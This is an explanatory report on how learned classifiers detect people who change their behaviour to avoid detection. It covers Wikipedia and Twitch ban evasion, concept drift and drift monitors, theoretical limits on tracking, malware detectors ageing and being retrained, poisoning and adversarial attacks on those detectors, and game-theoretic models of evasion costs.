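# Detecting people who adapt to avoid detection: what learned classifiers can and cannot track

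## Classifiers, changing data and an adversary who reacts

A classifier is a function that a computer fits to past cases with known answers. It gives each new case a score and flags the case if the score passes a threshold. Mail providers use classifiers against spam, banks use them against fraud, and websites use them against abusive users. People who suspect that someone is looking for them can change what they do. Researchers study this problem under names such as adversarial classification, strategic classification and adversarial concept drift. They want to know whether a function fitted to past behaviour can still find a person who changes behaviour to escape it.

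A detector is the whole system, including the classifier, the collection of data, the choice of threshold, the people who review flagged cases, and the procedure for updating. An evader is a person who knows or suspects that a detector exists and changes their behaviour to escape it.

### A banned user who comes back

Take a forum that bans a user for abuse. A week later the same person opens a new account and carries on. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied this on Wikipedia, where they call the banned account the parent and its successor the child. They assembled 8,551 parent–child pairs from groups of accounts that Wikipedia's moderators had already traced to one person. (When someone runs the accounts side by side, and not one after the other, the usual word is sockpuppetry.)

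A classifier's inputs are features, which are measurable properties of an account or of a pair of accounts. Niverthi and colleagues used the dates on which accounts opened and closed, the overlap between the pages that two accounts had edited, and several measures of how similar their writing was. They also considered how evaders might adapt before fitting the classifier. Usernames in a true pair are slightly more alike than those of unrelated accounts, but they left this feature out because a user can easily pick a new name, while changing writing habits takes more effort.

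A logistic regression computes the score from the features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A site sets the threshold separately and can have more than one. In 2021 Twitch, a livestreaming site, introduced a tool that compares people entering a chat with accounts that the channel has banned. According to the BBC's *Twitch unleashes AI tool to spot banned users*, the tool blocks the messages of a "likely" evader and lets those of a "possible" evader through. Moderators make the final decision. Silicon Republic reported that Twitch doesn't ban flagged accounts outright because the tool could flag innocent users and miss some evaders.

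Two rates describe those mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people join the forum in a year, and 100 of them are banned users coming back. The classifier flags 80 of the 100, so its true positive rate is 80 per cent. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 innocent newcomers, so its false positive rate is 5 per cent. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither rate means much without the other. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with a single figure, the area under the curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent case. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

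The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to targets, here 1 per cent. Bayes' rule uses it to give the odds that a flagged account belongs to a target: posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the account belongs to a target, divided by its probability if the account is innocent. For a flag, this ratio is 80 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 16. The prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are 16 to 99. Only about one flagged account in seven belongs to a banned user, which is the basic difficulty of screening for rare targets.

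Moderators of real forums seldom know the base rate. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) aimed for two innocent samples for each sockpuppet sample, a ratio they call arbitrary. They write that the true ratio would be too extreme for a model to learn from, and that even the ratio among accused users is impractical to obtain because Wikipedia does not archive the investigations of falsely accused accounts together. Niverthi and colleagues tested their early-detection classifier on about 57 innocent pairs for each true one, but that ratio also came from their sampling rules, so neither study's ratio gives the odds that a moderator faces.

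### Three ways for the data to change

A classifier works on new cases to the extent that they resemble those it was trained on. Concept drift is the loss of that resemblance over time. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Žliobaitė, 2010) defines it as a change in the source of the data, which consists of the frequency of each class and the distribution of features within each class. There is drift if the source differs between any two moments; otherwise the concept is stable. Random noise does not count as drift, because it can vary while the source remains the same.

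On the forum, this could mean several things. Returning users may become more common among newcomers, or either group may start to write differently. The same features may also come to mean something else. For instance, a new account that goes straight to an old quarrel may once have suggested a banned user, but this may no longer be a useful clue after a newspaper has covered the quarrel. Some authors reserve the term "concept drift" for this last case. *Drift Happens* (2026), for example, uses "covariate shift" for a change in the inputs alone, "label shift" for a change in class frequencies, and "concept drift" only for a change in the relation between inputs and answers. The wider sense is more convenient for describing evasion, since a returning user can cause any of the three.

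Drift also differs in how it unfolds over time, which Žliobaitė illustrates with a news reader called Kate. Drift is sudden when her interests change overnight because she gets an assignment on meat prices in New Zealand. It is gradual when an old and a new source coexist while the new one takes over, as when she increasingly prefers property news while thinking about buying a flat. Incremental drift consists of many steps, each too small to notice alone. Some interests also recur at no fixed interval, like her curiosity about Formula 1 drivers, which depends on the races and who won them.

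Most drift of this sort is natural concept drift, meaning that the change isn't a response to the classifier. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) lists seasons, changed demand and ageing sensors among the causes. On a forum, causes include school holidays and new slang.

A planned change differs from natural drift in that a person chose it and could have chosen to make it irregular. Suppose the banned user decides, before coming back, to take a new account on the first of each month and work through a list of topics drawn up in advance. The user may well hope that this confuses someone, but the plan does not depend on what the forum does. If the forum replaced its classifier or switched it off, the same posts would arrive on the same days. Researchers who study feedback between models and data call such a change exogenous, meaning that its cause lies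 outside the learner's own actions. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) contrasts it with endogenous shift, which the learner's own actions cause. The monthly plan is exogenous, like the school holidays, even though it is deliberate.

The third kind is adversarial drift, in which the data depend on the classifier because the user reacts to what it flags. Each update therefore changes the behaviour that the forum fitted the classifier to. Natural and planned changes would have happened in the same way without the classifier, so the forum can treat them as facts about the world and try to learn them.

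*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which treats spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer, already criticised the drift-handling methods of its day for ignoring that data changes in response to the classifier. Ordinary supervised learning assumes one fixed distribution of data, D. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) instead writes D(θ), where θ stands for the parameters of the model in use, so a different model means different data. In practice, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), after retraining on the shifted data "we will soon have the same problem again".

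Data can depend on the model without an adversary, though. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely, even though the borrower is not deceiving anyone. Dependence alone therefore does not identify the adversarial case, and *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives three conditions: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the deployed classifier, and the change is aimed at defeating that classifier. The first condition does not fully hold on a real forum, where innocent members also learn which words get a post held back and start avoiding them.

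The three kinds are hard to tell apart from a log of posts. Niverthi and colleagues compared child accounts with their parents and found that the children used more words of reasoning, such as "cause" and "know" (a score of 0.066 against 0.049), and slightly fewer sexual terms. In the 31.8 per cent of pairs where the child account had stayed active longer than its parent, the children swore a little less than their parents had, while in the other pairs they swore a little more. These differences could be adaptation to the moderators, but the people could equally have calmed down or taken up a different argument. Settling the question would require knowing what the same people would have done under different moderation, which a single history of events does not contain. The kinds also occur together. *Partially Performative Prediction* models the data at each step as a mixture of outside change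 and response to the model, with a weight between 0 and 1 that can vary from one step to the next.

### Four things a detector can look for

"Detecting the banned user" can mean at least four things, and published accuracy figures often concern only one of them.

The forum can look for a known forbidden act, such as a threat or a slur, without working out who is writing. This can catch a returned user who keeps doing what led to the ban, but not one who now posts politely. Even before their first ban, Wikipedia's evaders used fewer swear words than other banned accounts (0.0018 against 0.0026 on the word-count measure of Niverthi and colleagues).

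A detector can also look for any departure from normal behaviour. Raszewski and De Kock cite earlier work in which the number of a sockpuppet's edits, and the time between them, came to deviate from those of ordinary users. Such a detector can catch misdeeds that nobody has listed, but it will also flag eccentrics and enthusiastic beginners. A patient banned user may not stand out much. On Wikipedia, the typical future evader looked much more like an ordinary member than the typical banned user who did not come back. The evader had been active for about 18 days before the ban and had made 15 edits to 7 pages, about seven hours apart. The account that did not come back had lasted four hours and made three edits, minutes apart.

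A third possible target is the particular person. The classifier then judges whether the new account and the old one have the same owner, regardless of whether either behaves normally. Niverthi and colleagues measured page overlap as the number of pages that both accounts had edited divided by the number that either had edited. It averaged 0.12 for true pairs of old ("parent") and new ("child") accounts, and 0.0001 for parents paired with unrelated malicious accounts. Given a child account and a list of candidate parents, their system reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97, where a case counts 1 if the true parent comes first in the list, one half if it comes second, and so on. That is a very good result, but the task was made easier by assuming that the child account belonged to an evader and that the true parent was on the list.

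The last target is the act of hiding. A person who suppresses their natural style might write oddly, and a detector might pick up the oddness. On the forum, this would flag the returned user as someone who is concealing something, but it would not identify them or show that they had ever been banned. Innocent people also have reasons to hide, and Niverthi and colleagues note that some Wikipedia contributors could face threats to their careers or personal safety if their real identities were discovered.

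Success at one of these does not carry over to another. Even a perfect match between accounts doesn't show whether the new one is doing harm, since, as Niverthi and colleagues point out, a banned user may return and behave well. They left such cases out of their data, and a perfect abuse filter would miss them too. Scores also vary with small changes to the task within a single study. Using much the same kinds of features, Niverthi and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.78 when predicting which banned accounts would return, 0.85 when separating returned users from harmless newcomers after three edits, and 0.90 when separating them from other malicious accounts at the time of a ban. Language features alone reached only 0.555 when predicting which accounts would return, which is close to chance.

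Recognising a person is also a different task from recognising that person in disguise, and a careless experiment can confuse the two. Raszewski and De Kock observe that earlier sockpuppet studies trained on a mixture of accounts from the same owner. If the owner had changed style on some of them, the disguise was already in the training data. Raszewski and De Kock instead train on only the owner's most active account and test on the rest, which is closer to the position of a moderator with one suspect. They add that features of writing style usually rest on the assumption that the author is not trying to evade detection.

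### Two questions inside one

Whether a learned classifier can keep up with an evader involves two questions: whether it can follow changes that appear in its data, and whether it can find someone who keeps everything useful out of that data.

The usual set-up for learning under drift matches the first. As Žliobaitė describes it, a case arrives, the classifier predicts its label, and then the true label becomes available and joins the training data. Most methods assume, often implicitly, that the next case will come from the same source as the latest ones. On the forum, moderators supply the true labels. If a moderator catches the returned user, the new account and its new habits become a labelled example that the next version of the classifier can use. How well this works depends on how fast the labels arrive and how fast the user changes habits.

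If nobody catches the returned user, no such example exists. Worse, the account may go into the training data as an innocent one. Niverthi and colleagues drew their harmless accounts from the general population of Wikipedia editors, so any undiscovered evader among them would have counted as harmless. Their true pairs include only people whom moderators caught twice. One of their more encouraging findings is that the classifier did about as well on evaders whose second account outlived the first (an AUC of 0.909) as on the others (0.898). But both groups ended in a ban, so these figures don't measure how well the classifier detects people who were never found. Those people may be the majority, since Niverthi and colleagues cite official Reddit statistics showing that moderators identify only 10 per cent of ban evaders. That estimate must rest on some other way of counting the evaders whom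 moderators missed.

Sethi and Kantardzic describe the extreme result, in which malicious cases match innocent ones on every feature the system records. Retraining on those features then cannot separate the two, however many examples the forum collects, so the defender has to measure something else.

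## Updating a classifier as behaviour changes

When an evader's new habits show up in the recorded features, the forum can refit its classifier to them. Theorists have worked out a limit on how well such tracking can work, and researchers who study malware (software written to do harm) have measured how fast classifiers lose accuracy in practice.

### The update cycle

A forum follows roughly the same steps each time it updates its classifier. It records the features and scores of new accounts and monitors them for change. If it finds enough change, it selects some recent accounts for moderators to examine and label. Engineers refit the classifier on the new labels, set a threshold and deploy the new version, and the monitoring starts again. Some operators skip the monitoring and retrain every month.

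Researchers call the component that watches for change a drift detector, but this report calls it a drift monitor because "detector" already means the whole system. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes monitors that give two levels of signal. After a warning, the system starts saving recent cases and trains a replacement classifier on them in the background. If a drift signal follows, the replacement takes over. Waiting for a warning avoids a good deal of training, but false alarms trigger unnecessary training, and the monitor may miss a small or local change.

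### Noticing a change

Error-based monitors track how often the classifier is wrong. Suppose the forum's classifier has misclassified 5 per cent of labelled accounts. If nothing has changed, it should make about 20 errors on the next 400, with a standard deviation of 4.4. A monitor set to three standard deviations above the average would raise an alarm at 34 errors. The Drift Detection Method, one of the earliest monitors of this kind, also uses the standard deviation of the errors. A later variant measures the distance between one error and the next, which makes it better at detecting slow change but less sensitive to sudden change. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, compares the average error rates in the older and newer parts of a window of cases and reports drift when they differ by more than a threshold.

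All of these need correct labels soon after each prediction. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) points out that labels in malware detection usually arrive late. On the forum, undiscovered evaders are labelled innocent, so a low score for one of them counts as correct, and successful evasion makes the classifier appear to perform well.

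Distribution-based monitors compare the features of recent cases with those of earlier ones, so they don't need labels. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them. One draws a boundary around most of the data and tracks the ratio of cases outside it to cases inside. Another sorts successive batches into clusters and checks whether the clusters have become more or less distinct. The third uses maximum mean discrepancy, which adds up the average similarity within each of two samples and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. A value near zero means the samples look alike. To test whether a larger value could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles cases between the samples and recomputes the statistic.

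But such a monitor reacts to any change in the features, so the school holidays could set it off. It may also miss rare evaders. In the forum example, returned users made up 1 per cent of 10,000 newcomers in a year. Even if all of them changed every habit at once, the share of newcomers with any given property could shift by at most one percentage point. With about 830 newcomers a month, a share of around 50 per cent fluctuates by 1.7 points through chance alone.

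Kalný and colleagues compared successive classifiers instead of successive data. They fitted decision trees to timestamped malware from six families, turned each tree into a set of rules, and measured how much the rules changed from one period to the next. If rule changes are a good warning sign, they should correlate with changes in accuracy. The correlation was positive for every pair of families in only one setting, which used two-month periods and a measure based on which features the rules relied on. No method was best for all pairs, so an operator can't assume that a monitor that worked on one kind of malware will work on another.

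### Choosing cases to label

Labelling is usually the most time-consuming part of the cycle. Kuppa and Le-Khac (2022) estimate in *Learn to Adapt* that if a web stream has more than a million samples a day, labelling 0.01 per cent of them, or about a hundred, would take analysts eight hours. To label a suspicious program, an expert may have to take it apart, or run it in a sealed environment called a sandbox and study what it does.

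Active learning aims to label the cases that would improve the classifier most. It might select cases that score close to the threshold, or those least like anything in the training data. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) analyses a formal version in which the algorithm predicts the label for every case and then decides whether to request the true one.

This works for new behaviour that looks odd. An evader who passes for an ordinary member gets a confidently low score, so the account seldom reaches a moderator. Random checks would find such people eventually. In the forum example, the classifier flagged 575 accounts and left 9,425 unflagged, and 20 of the unflagged accounts belonged to returned users. A moderator picking unflagged accounts at random would have to examine about 470 on average to find one. A later section covers what can be inferred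 when most labels are missing.

### Refitting with few labels

Engineers can replace the old classifier with one trained on all the data, or continue training the old one on the new labels. Citing earlier work from their group, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) write in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* that neither method works well when labels are scarce. They study domain adaptation, an alternative that makes old labels useful for new data.

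Their detector, AdvDA, is trained on a large set of older labelled programs and a small set of newer ones. It has three neural networks. The first turns each program into a list of 512 numbers. The second uses those numbers to classify the program as malicious or benign, and the third uses them to predict whether the program comes from the old set or the new one. Training adjusts the first network so that the malware classification becomes more accurate and the age prediction less accurate. If this succeeds, the numbers keep what separates malware from ordinary software and lose much of what separates old programs from new ones. The labels on the old programs can then help classify new ones.

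This still takes a fair number of labels. Li and colleagues used 500 from each month, because with fewer, the threshold for a low false positive rate rose towards 1 and the detector accepted almost nothing as a match. Every refitted version also needs its own threshold. Li and colleagues set theirs on benign programs from the older period, because the benign files had no dates, and assumed that ordinary software had not changed. A forum could not safely assume this of its innocent members. If their habits change, a threshold that gave a 5 per cent false positive rate last year may give a different rate now.

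### A limit on tracking

Training on a longer window of past examples reduces the error from having too little data but increases the error from out-of-date examples. Some error remains even at the best window length, and a short calculation gives its size up to constants and logarithmic factors.

Let w be the number of recent labelled examples in the window. Let d be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the family of classifiers from which the computer chooses. The VC dimension measures the family's complexity as the largest number of cases it can divide into flagged and unflagged in every possible way. For linear classifiers with n features, d is n + 1. Let Δ be the drift per example, which is the probability that the right answer for a randomly drawn case changes between one labelled example and the next.

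Suppose that some classifier in the family is always right. If nothing drifted, the error from having only w examples would be about d/w. With drift, the oldest example is w steps out of date, and up to a fraction wΔ of the right answers may have changed since then. Adding the two gives

error ≈ d/w + wΔ.

A larger w makes d/w smaller and Δw larger. Their sum is smallest when its derivative, −d/w² + Δ, is zero, which happens at w = √(d/Δ). Both terms then equal √(dΔ), so the error is about 2√(dΔ).

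When d = 100 and Δ is 10⁻⁶, meaning that one right answer in a million changes with each example, the best window is 10,000 examples and the error is about 2 per cent. If Δ is a hundred times larger, at 10⁻⁴, the best window shrinks to 1,000 examples and the error grows tenfold, to about 20 per cent. Δ measures change per labelled example, so faster labelling reduces it. If a forum labels four times as many accounts a week while behaviour changes at the same speed, Δ falls to a quarter and the error halves.

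Helmbold and Long (1994) proved a rigorous version of this rough calculation in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*. Their algorithm ignores examples beyond a certain age and picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest of the rest. For a target error ε, it can tolerate drift Δ up to a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). Leaving out the logarithm and solving for ε gives an error proportional to √(dΔ), as in the rough calculation. The constants are still unknown, so figures such as 2 and 20 per cent show the scale of the error and aren't predictions for a particular forum.

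No cleverer algorithm can do much better in general. Helmbold and Long showed that for linear classifiers, and for classifiers that draw a box around the targets, no algorithm can tolerate drift faster than a constant times ε²/d, even with unlimited computing power. They illustrate why with a water truck driving down a dusty road. The truck is equally likely to be spraying or empty, and the learner has to guess whether randomly chosen points on the road are wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The first time a chosen point lies behind the truck, the learner can only guess, and is wrong half the time, but then learns whether the truck is spraying. With n trucks on n roads, each independently spraying or empty, the learner has to discover this for every truck while they all keep moving. On the forum, a new habit likewise stays unknown until a labelled example of it arrives.

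Later work has upheld and refined Helmbold and Long's result. Hanneke and colleagues report that Long removed the logarithmic factor in 1999. Their method gets roughly the same accuracy without knowing the drift rate in advance, which is useful because a forum doesn't know how fast its users' behaviour is changing. The algorithm finds the longest recent stretch of examples on which some classifier still makes few mistakes, and this stretch gets shorter when behaviour changes quickly. The guarantee also covers uneven drift, such as long stable periods interrupted by an occasional complete change in behaviour.

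The assumption that some classifier is always right is more of a problem, since a troll and a harmless enthusiast may have accounts with identical features. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, by Mohri and Muñoz Medina, covers the case where even the best classifier makes mistakes. The error from limited data then falls only as √(d/w). Minimising √(d/w) + wΔ gives an error of about 3(dΔ/4)^(1/3) beyond that of the best classifier. With d = 100, this is about 9 per cent for the slow drift above and 41 per cent for the fast drift. These figures again ignore constants, but earlier work by Barve and Long showed that the cube root can't be improved in general.

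Mohri and Muñoz Medina also use a measure of drift that counts a change only to the extent that it alters the error of some classifier in the family. In one of their examples, the old and new data hardly overlap, but the available classifiers use only the horizontal position of each point, which has the same distribution as before, so there is no drift by this measure. Similarly, a classifier that uses only the timing of a forum's posts remains as accurate when members take up new slang.

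### Assumptions that an evader breaks

Rip van Winkle learns the right answer each day, but moderators may take weeks to learn it, or never find out. The rough calculation can allow for a fixed delay. If labels arrive L examples late, even the newest is L steps out of date, and the error grows by about LΔ. With the fast drift of the earlier example, a delay of 1,000 examples raises the error from 20 to 30 per cent. The calculation does not cover evaders who are never correctly labelled.

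The bound also requires drift to be slow. Helmbold and Long point out that if an adversary can switch at random between making every answer yes and making every answer no, no algorithm can expect to be right more than half the time. A forum member can't change everything at will, but can drop several habits in one evening.

Helmbold and Long's model also assumes that the adversary chooses the whole sequence of changes before the learner receives its first example. This describes planned change better than evasion. Kuh, Petsche and Rivest had already studied adversaries that can see the examples the learner has received so far. An evader may also know something about the classifier's decisions, which makes the problem a game between two players, the subject of the next section.

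Even when all its assumptions hold, the guarantee may be of little use for rare targets, because it concerns the average error over all cases. If 1 per cent of a forum's newcomers are returned users, a classifier that flags nobody has an error of only 1 per cent. A classifier with a tracking error of 2 per cent could therefore miss every returned user. The forum needs to measure the true and false positive rates separately, on new data.

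### Ageing and recovery in malware detection

Malware offers the best material for such measurements because researchers have large collections of dated, labelled files, so they can train a classifier on one period and test it on later ones. Not all earlier experiments did this. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury and colleagues criticised experiments that trained a classifier on programs newer than some of those in the test, which gives it information a real detector would not have. They also criticised tests with an unrealistic proportion of malware, which are misleading. More recent studies generally keep the dates in order, but the dates themselves are imperfect. Kalný and colleagues had to drop about 10 per cent of their samples because the creation date in the file was inconsistent with the date when someone first submitted the file to a scanning service.

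In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) measured how a malware classifier's performance changed over time on BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs from September 2019 to September 2020. They trained a standard classifier, built from decision trees, on the first month and tested it on the months that followed. It used static features, which software can read from a file without running it. Its F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the true positive rate with the share of flagged programs that are malware, fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year.

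Monthly updates recovered part of the loss. Averaged over all months, the true positive rate was 93.6 per cent without updates and 95.8 per cent with them, so the updated classifier missed about a third less malware. The false positive rate also fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent. The benefit was larger than average towards the end of the year, when the original classifier was oldest.

Saul and colleagues also tried to avoid the need for updates by choosing features that change more slowly. A malware author can disguise a file fairly easily, but the program still has to do its work, and a sandbox records what it does. The researchers gave the sandbox reports on first-month malware to a large language model, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, and had it write rules for recognising suspicious behaviour. The model produced 13,998 rules, and they discarded every rule that flagged a benign program from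 the same month or failed certain technical checks, leaving 8,648. This filtering was important because the model on its own produced too many false positives. When asked for direct verdicts on 1,000 reports, it caught 96.2 per cent of the malware but also flagged 8.8 per cent of the benign programs.

The full system, Trident, takes a majority vote between the static classifier, the rules and the language model's classification based on the report. Its average true positive rate was 96.4 per cent, with a false positive rate of 0.03 per cent, and its F1 was still 0.975 after a year without retraining. This suggests the choice of features can matter as much as the frequency of updates. However, the malware dates from 2019 and 2020 and the language model is several years newer, so its training data may have included published reports on the same malware families. A fairer test would use malware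 that appeared after the model was trained.

Classifiers may also not need retraining every month. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared never retraining, retraining at fixed intervals, and retraining only when a monitor signalled drift. Their 400 experiments covered four types of classifier, 20 combinations of malware families and three monitors. Retraining on a signal was far more accurate than never retraining. It was only slightly less accurate than retraining at fixed intervals, and it required fewer new models. Kalný and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mishra and Stamp in which retraining on a signal avoided about 40 per cent of the retraining and reduced accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. They also cite work by Ceschin and colleagues on two collections of Android apps, where updating the choice of features along with the classifier improved F1 by 22 and 9 per cent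 over updating the classifier alone.

Detection can be much harder than it was on BODMAS. Li and colleagues used Windows malware from 2024, in which between 27 and 50 per cent of the families each month had not appeared the month before. They trained AdvDA on malware from March to May together with 500 labelled programs from a later month, then tested it on the month after that. They did this for each test month from August to December. After adaptation, and before anyone attacked the detector, it caught an average of 70 per cent of the malware with thresholds for false positive rates of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. The gap between this and the 96 per cent on BODMAS reflects different data, features and thresholds as well as a different pace of change, so it doesn't show which system is better.

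These experiments show that regular updates can recover much of the performance a classifier loses as its training data age. They are weaker evidence about how well updating works against someone trying to evade the classifier. Malware changes for many reasons, including bug fixes, new functions and new versions of programming tools. Some malware writers do check their programs against public scanning services before releasing them, as Saul and colleagues note, but the people who wrote the BODMAS malware were not reacting to a classifier that researchers fitted to it years later. In the previous section's terms, the experiments measure a mixture of natural drift and adaptation to other people's detectors.

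### How updating can fail under attack

A system that updates itself gives an evader new targets: the monitor that decides when to retrain, and the data on which it retrains.

Many drift monitors compare the data in two windows of time. Hinder and colleagues proved that the common versions of this design miss certain kinds of drift completely, however much data they collect. They illustrate this with leak detection in a water network, where demand varies with the day of the week. A monitor that compares one day with the next reports every weekend as a change, while one that compares whole weeks ignores the weekly pattern and mostly responds to the leak. Ignoring that pattern is useful here, but the monitor would also miss an unwelcome change that repeated every week.

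Simulations by Hinder and colleagues agreed with their theory almost perfectly. In one, the data changed periodically, and a monitor with two sliding windows of 100 cases did not detect the change. The smallest p-value in a stream (the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing had changed) was typically between 0.27 and 0.39, far too high to trigger an alarm. Monitors that compared recent data with everything since the start detected the same drift easily, though they missed other patterns. Running several monitors together helps, because a change goes undetected only if all of them miss it. The researchers add that monitors which look for any change inside a single window do not have this particular weakness.

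An attacker may also want to trigger the drift alarm. Poisoning means feeding a detector misleading data so that its next update makes it worse. Korycki and Krawczyk describe poisoning that imitates drift, using either scattered false cases or an entire invented pattern. The system may then retrain in response to a change that never happened, or adapt more slowly to a real one. According to Korycki and Krawczyk, existing monitors can't tell real drift from false drift because their designers assumed that every change comes from the source of the data. They propose a monitor that learns a compressed description of the data and signals drift when it can no longer reconstruct new cases well. Its training method limits the influence of corrupted examples. The monitor withstood injected false data in their experiments, but those tests can't show how it would perform against an attacker who had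 studied it.

Kuppa and Le-Khac worry about slower manipulation. They consider an industrial plant where software monitors sensor readings for signs of intrusion and is periodically retrained on recent data. An attacker who controls some of the sensors could shift the readings so gradually that neither the intrusion detector nor the drift monitor raises an alarm. The system records the altered readings as normal, and the next version of the classifier is trained on them. After enough rounds of retraining, the classifier treats the readings the attacker wants as normal.

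Under the tracking bound, fast drift calls for a short window, but a short window also gives each poisoned example more weight. Fifty poisoned examples make up 0.5 per cent of a window of 10,000 and 5 per cent of a window of 1,000. Keeping a permanent stock of old, trusted examples limits the damage, but it also makes the classifier adapt more slowly when behaviour really changes.

Making a classifier stricter can also make it harder to recover from an attack. In *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) distinguish between delaying an attack and recovering from it quickly. A classifier that accepts only a narrow range of behaviour as innocent delays attacks because it is hard to evade. But anyone who does evade it must behave almost exactly like an innocent user, which leaves later versions of the classifier little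 to separate them by. A looser classifier lets more evaders through, but they remain easier to distinguish from innocent users once the defender notices them. Sethi and colleagues therefore suggest concealing which features matter, so that evaders don't learn to imitate all of them. This protection lasts only until evaders find out which features those are.

### An adaptive detector under two kinds of attack

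Researchers have mostly studied drift and deliberate evasion separately. Li and colleagues combined the two by testing two attacks on AdvDA after it had adapted to recent malware. In the first, the attacker knows everything about the model and directly alters its numerical inputs, within a fixed limit and without having to produce a working program. In the second, the attacker alters the program itself, which must still work, and sees only the score the detector gives it.

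The researchers counted an attack as successful if the detector caught a malicious program before it was altered but missed it afterwards. To compare detectors fairly, they attacked only programs that all nine detector versions in the study had caught, so the results describe the malware that was easiest to detect. This left 54 to 541 programs, depending on the month and the threshold.

Altered inputs defeated the undefended detector every time, while altered programs did so in 13 per cent of cases. The lower rate is due more to AdvDA's resistance than to weakness in the attack, which succeeded over 90 per cent of the time against an older type of detector. Li and colleagues think AdvDA resists the attack because the alterations affect only small parts of the file, and a network that responds to the overall structure largely ignores them.

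As a defence, they continued the training with altered examples. Training against a mild form of input alteration reduced that attack's success to 3.2 per cent. Training against altered programs reduced the other attack's success from 13 to 5.1 per cent. The table gives average results for the main variants, including results against a stronger form of input alteration.

| Altered examples used in training | Success of stronger input alteration | Success of altered programs | Unaltered malware caught |
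| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Mildly altered inputs | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Strongly altered inputs | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Altered programs, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Altered programs, old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

The figure of 3.2 per cent for input alteration thus depends on the attacker staying within the limit the defender assumed. The same detector failed against about three quarters of the stronger attacks. Training for the stronger attack made these failures much less common, but the detector then caught only 57.5 per cent of unaltered malware, down from 70.3. In the last row, adding altered versions of the older malware lowered the success rate of altered programs by another two percentage points, but the share of unaltered malware caught fell by more than half, and preparation took about 77 times as long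 as for the undefended version.

Protection did not carry over from one attack to the other. Both detectors trained on altered programs still failed against every altered input. Training on altered inputs made no consistent difference against altered programs, with success rates of 10 to 15 per cent compared with 13 per cent for the undefended detector. The attack on inputs may be unrealistic for an outsider, who seldom knows the whole model and has to deliver a program that runs. Even so, a defender who has prepared for one way of changing behaviour can't assume any protection against another.

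Li and colleagues suggest running several specialised classifiers side by side and flagging a program if any of them does. An evader would then have to get past all of them with the same program. They did not test this, and it would produce more false alarms than a single classifier. Two classifiers that each flag 1 per cent of harmless programs could together flag as many as 2 per cent.

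## When the change is a response to the classifier

The tracking methods in the previous section detect a change only after it has happened. If the change is a response to the classifier, a defender can try to predict it, but needs some idea of what evaders want and what they would give up by making each change. Researchers usually treat the problem as a game. A player's best response is the action that serves them best given what the other player does. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

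### Costs and gains on both sides

Dalvi and colleagues gave each player a utility, which is a number for how good an outcome is for that player. Averaged over all cases, the two utilities are

defender: value of the verdicts − cost of measuring features

evader: value of the verdicts − cost of changing features.

Each player values a verdict differently, and a player's losses needn't be financial. For example, a spammer can rewrite a message until it gets through, but the new version may no longer sell anything. In this model, only the evader alters cases, and innocent people behave as before.

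The classifier is naive Bayes, which applies Bayes' rule one feature at a time and treats the features as independent within each class. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood ratios into a sum. Each feature then raises or lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount, and the classifier flags a case if the total is above the threshold. To avoid being flagged, an evader has to lower the total by at least the amount it exceeds the threshold.

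The evader looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets the case past the classifier, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. The evader makes these changes only if they cost less than the difference in value between passing and being caught, and otherwise leaves the case unchanged.

### Why costly features matter

In one example, a case scores 3.0 log-odds above the threshold, so its odds of being malicious are about 20 times the odds at the threshold. Getting it past the classifier is worth 6 to the evader, who can make three changes.

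| Change | Reduction in score | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 4 |
| B | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 1.5 | 3 |

No single change lowers the score enough. A and B together lower it by 3.5 at a cost of 6, and A and C lower it by the same amount at a cost of 7. B and C lower it by exactly the required 3.0 at a cost of 5. That is less than 6, so the evader makes both changes and ends up 1 ahead.

Now suppose the defender raises the cost of C to 5. B and C together then cost 7, and the least costly way to evade the classifier is A and B, at 6. The gain is also 6, so evasion no longer brings a net benefit. The classifier's weights have not changed, and it is no more accurate on unaltered cases.

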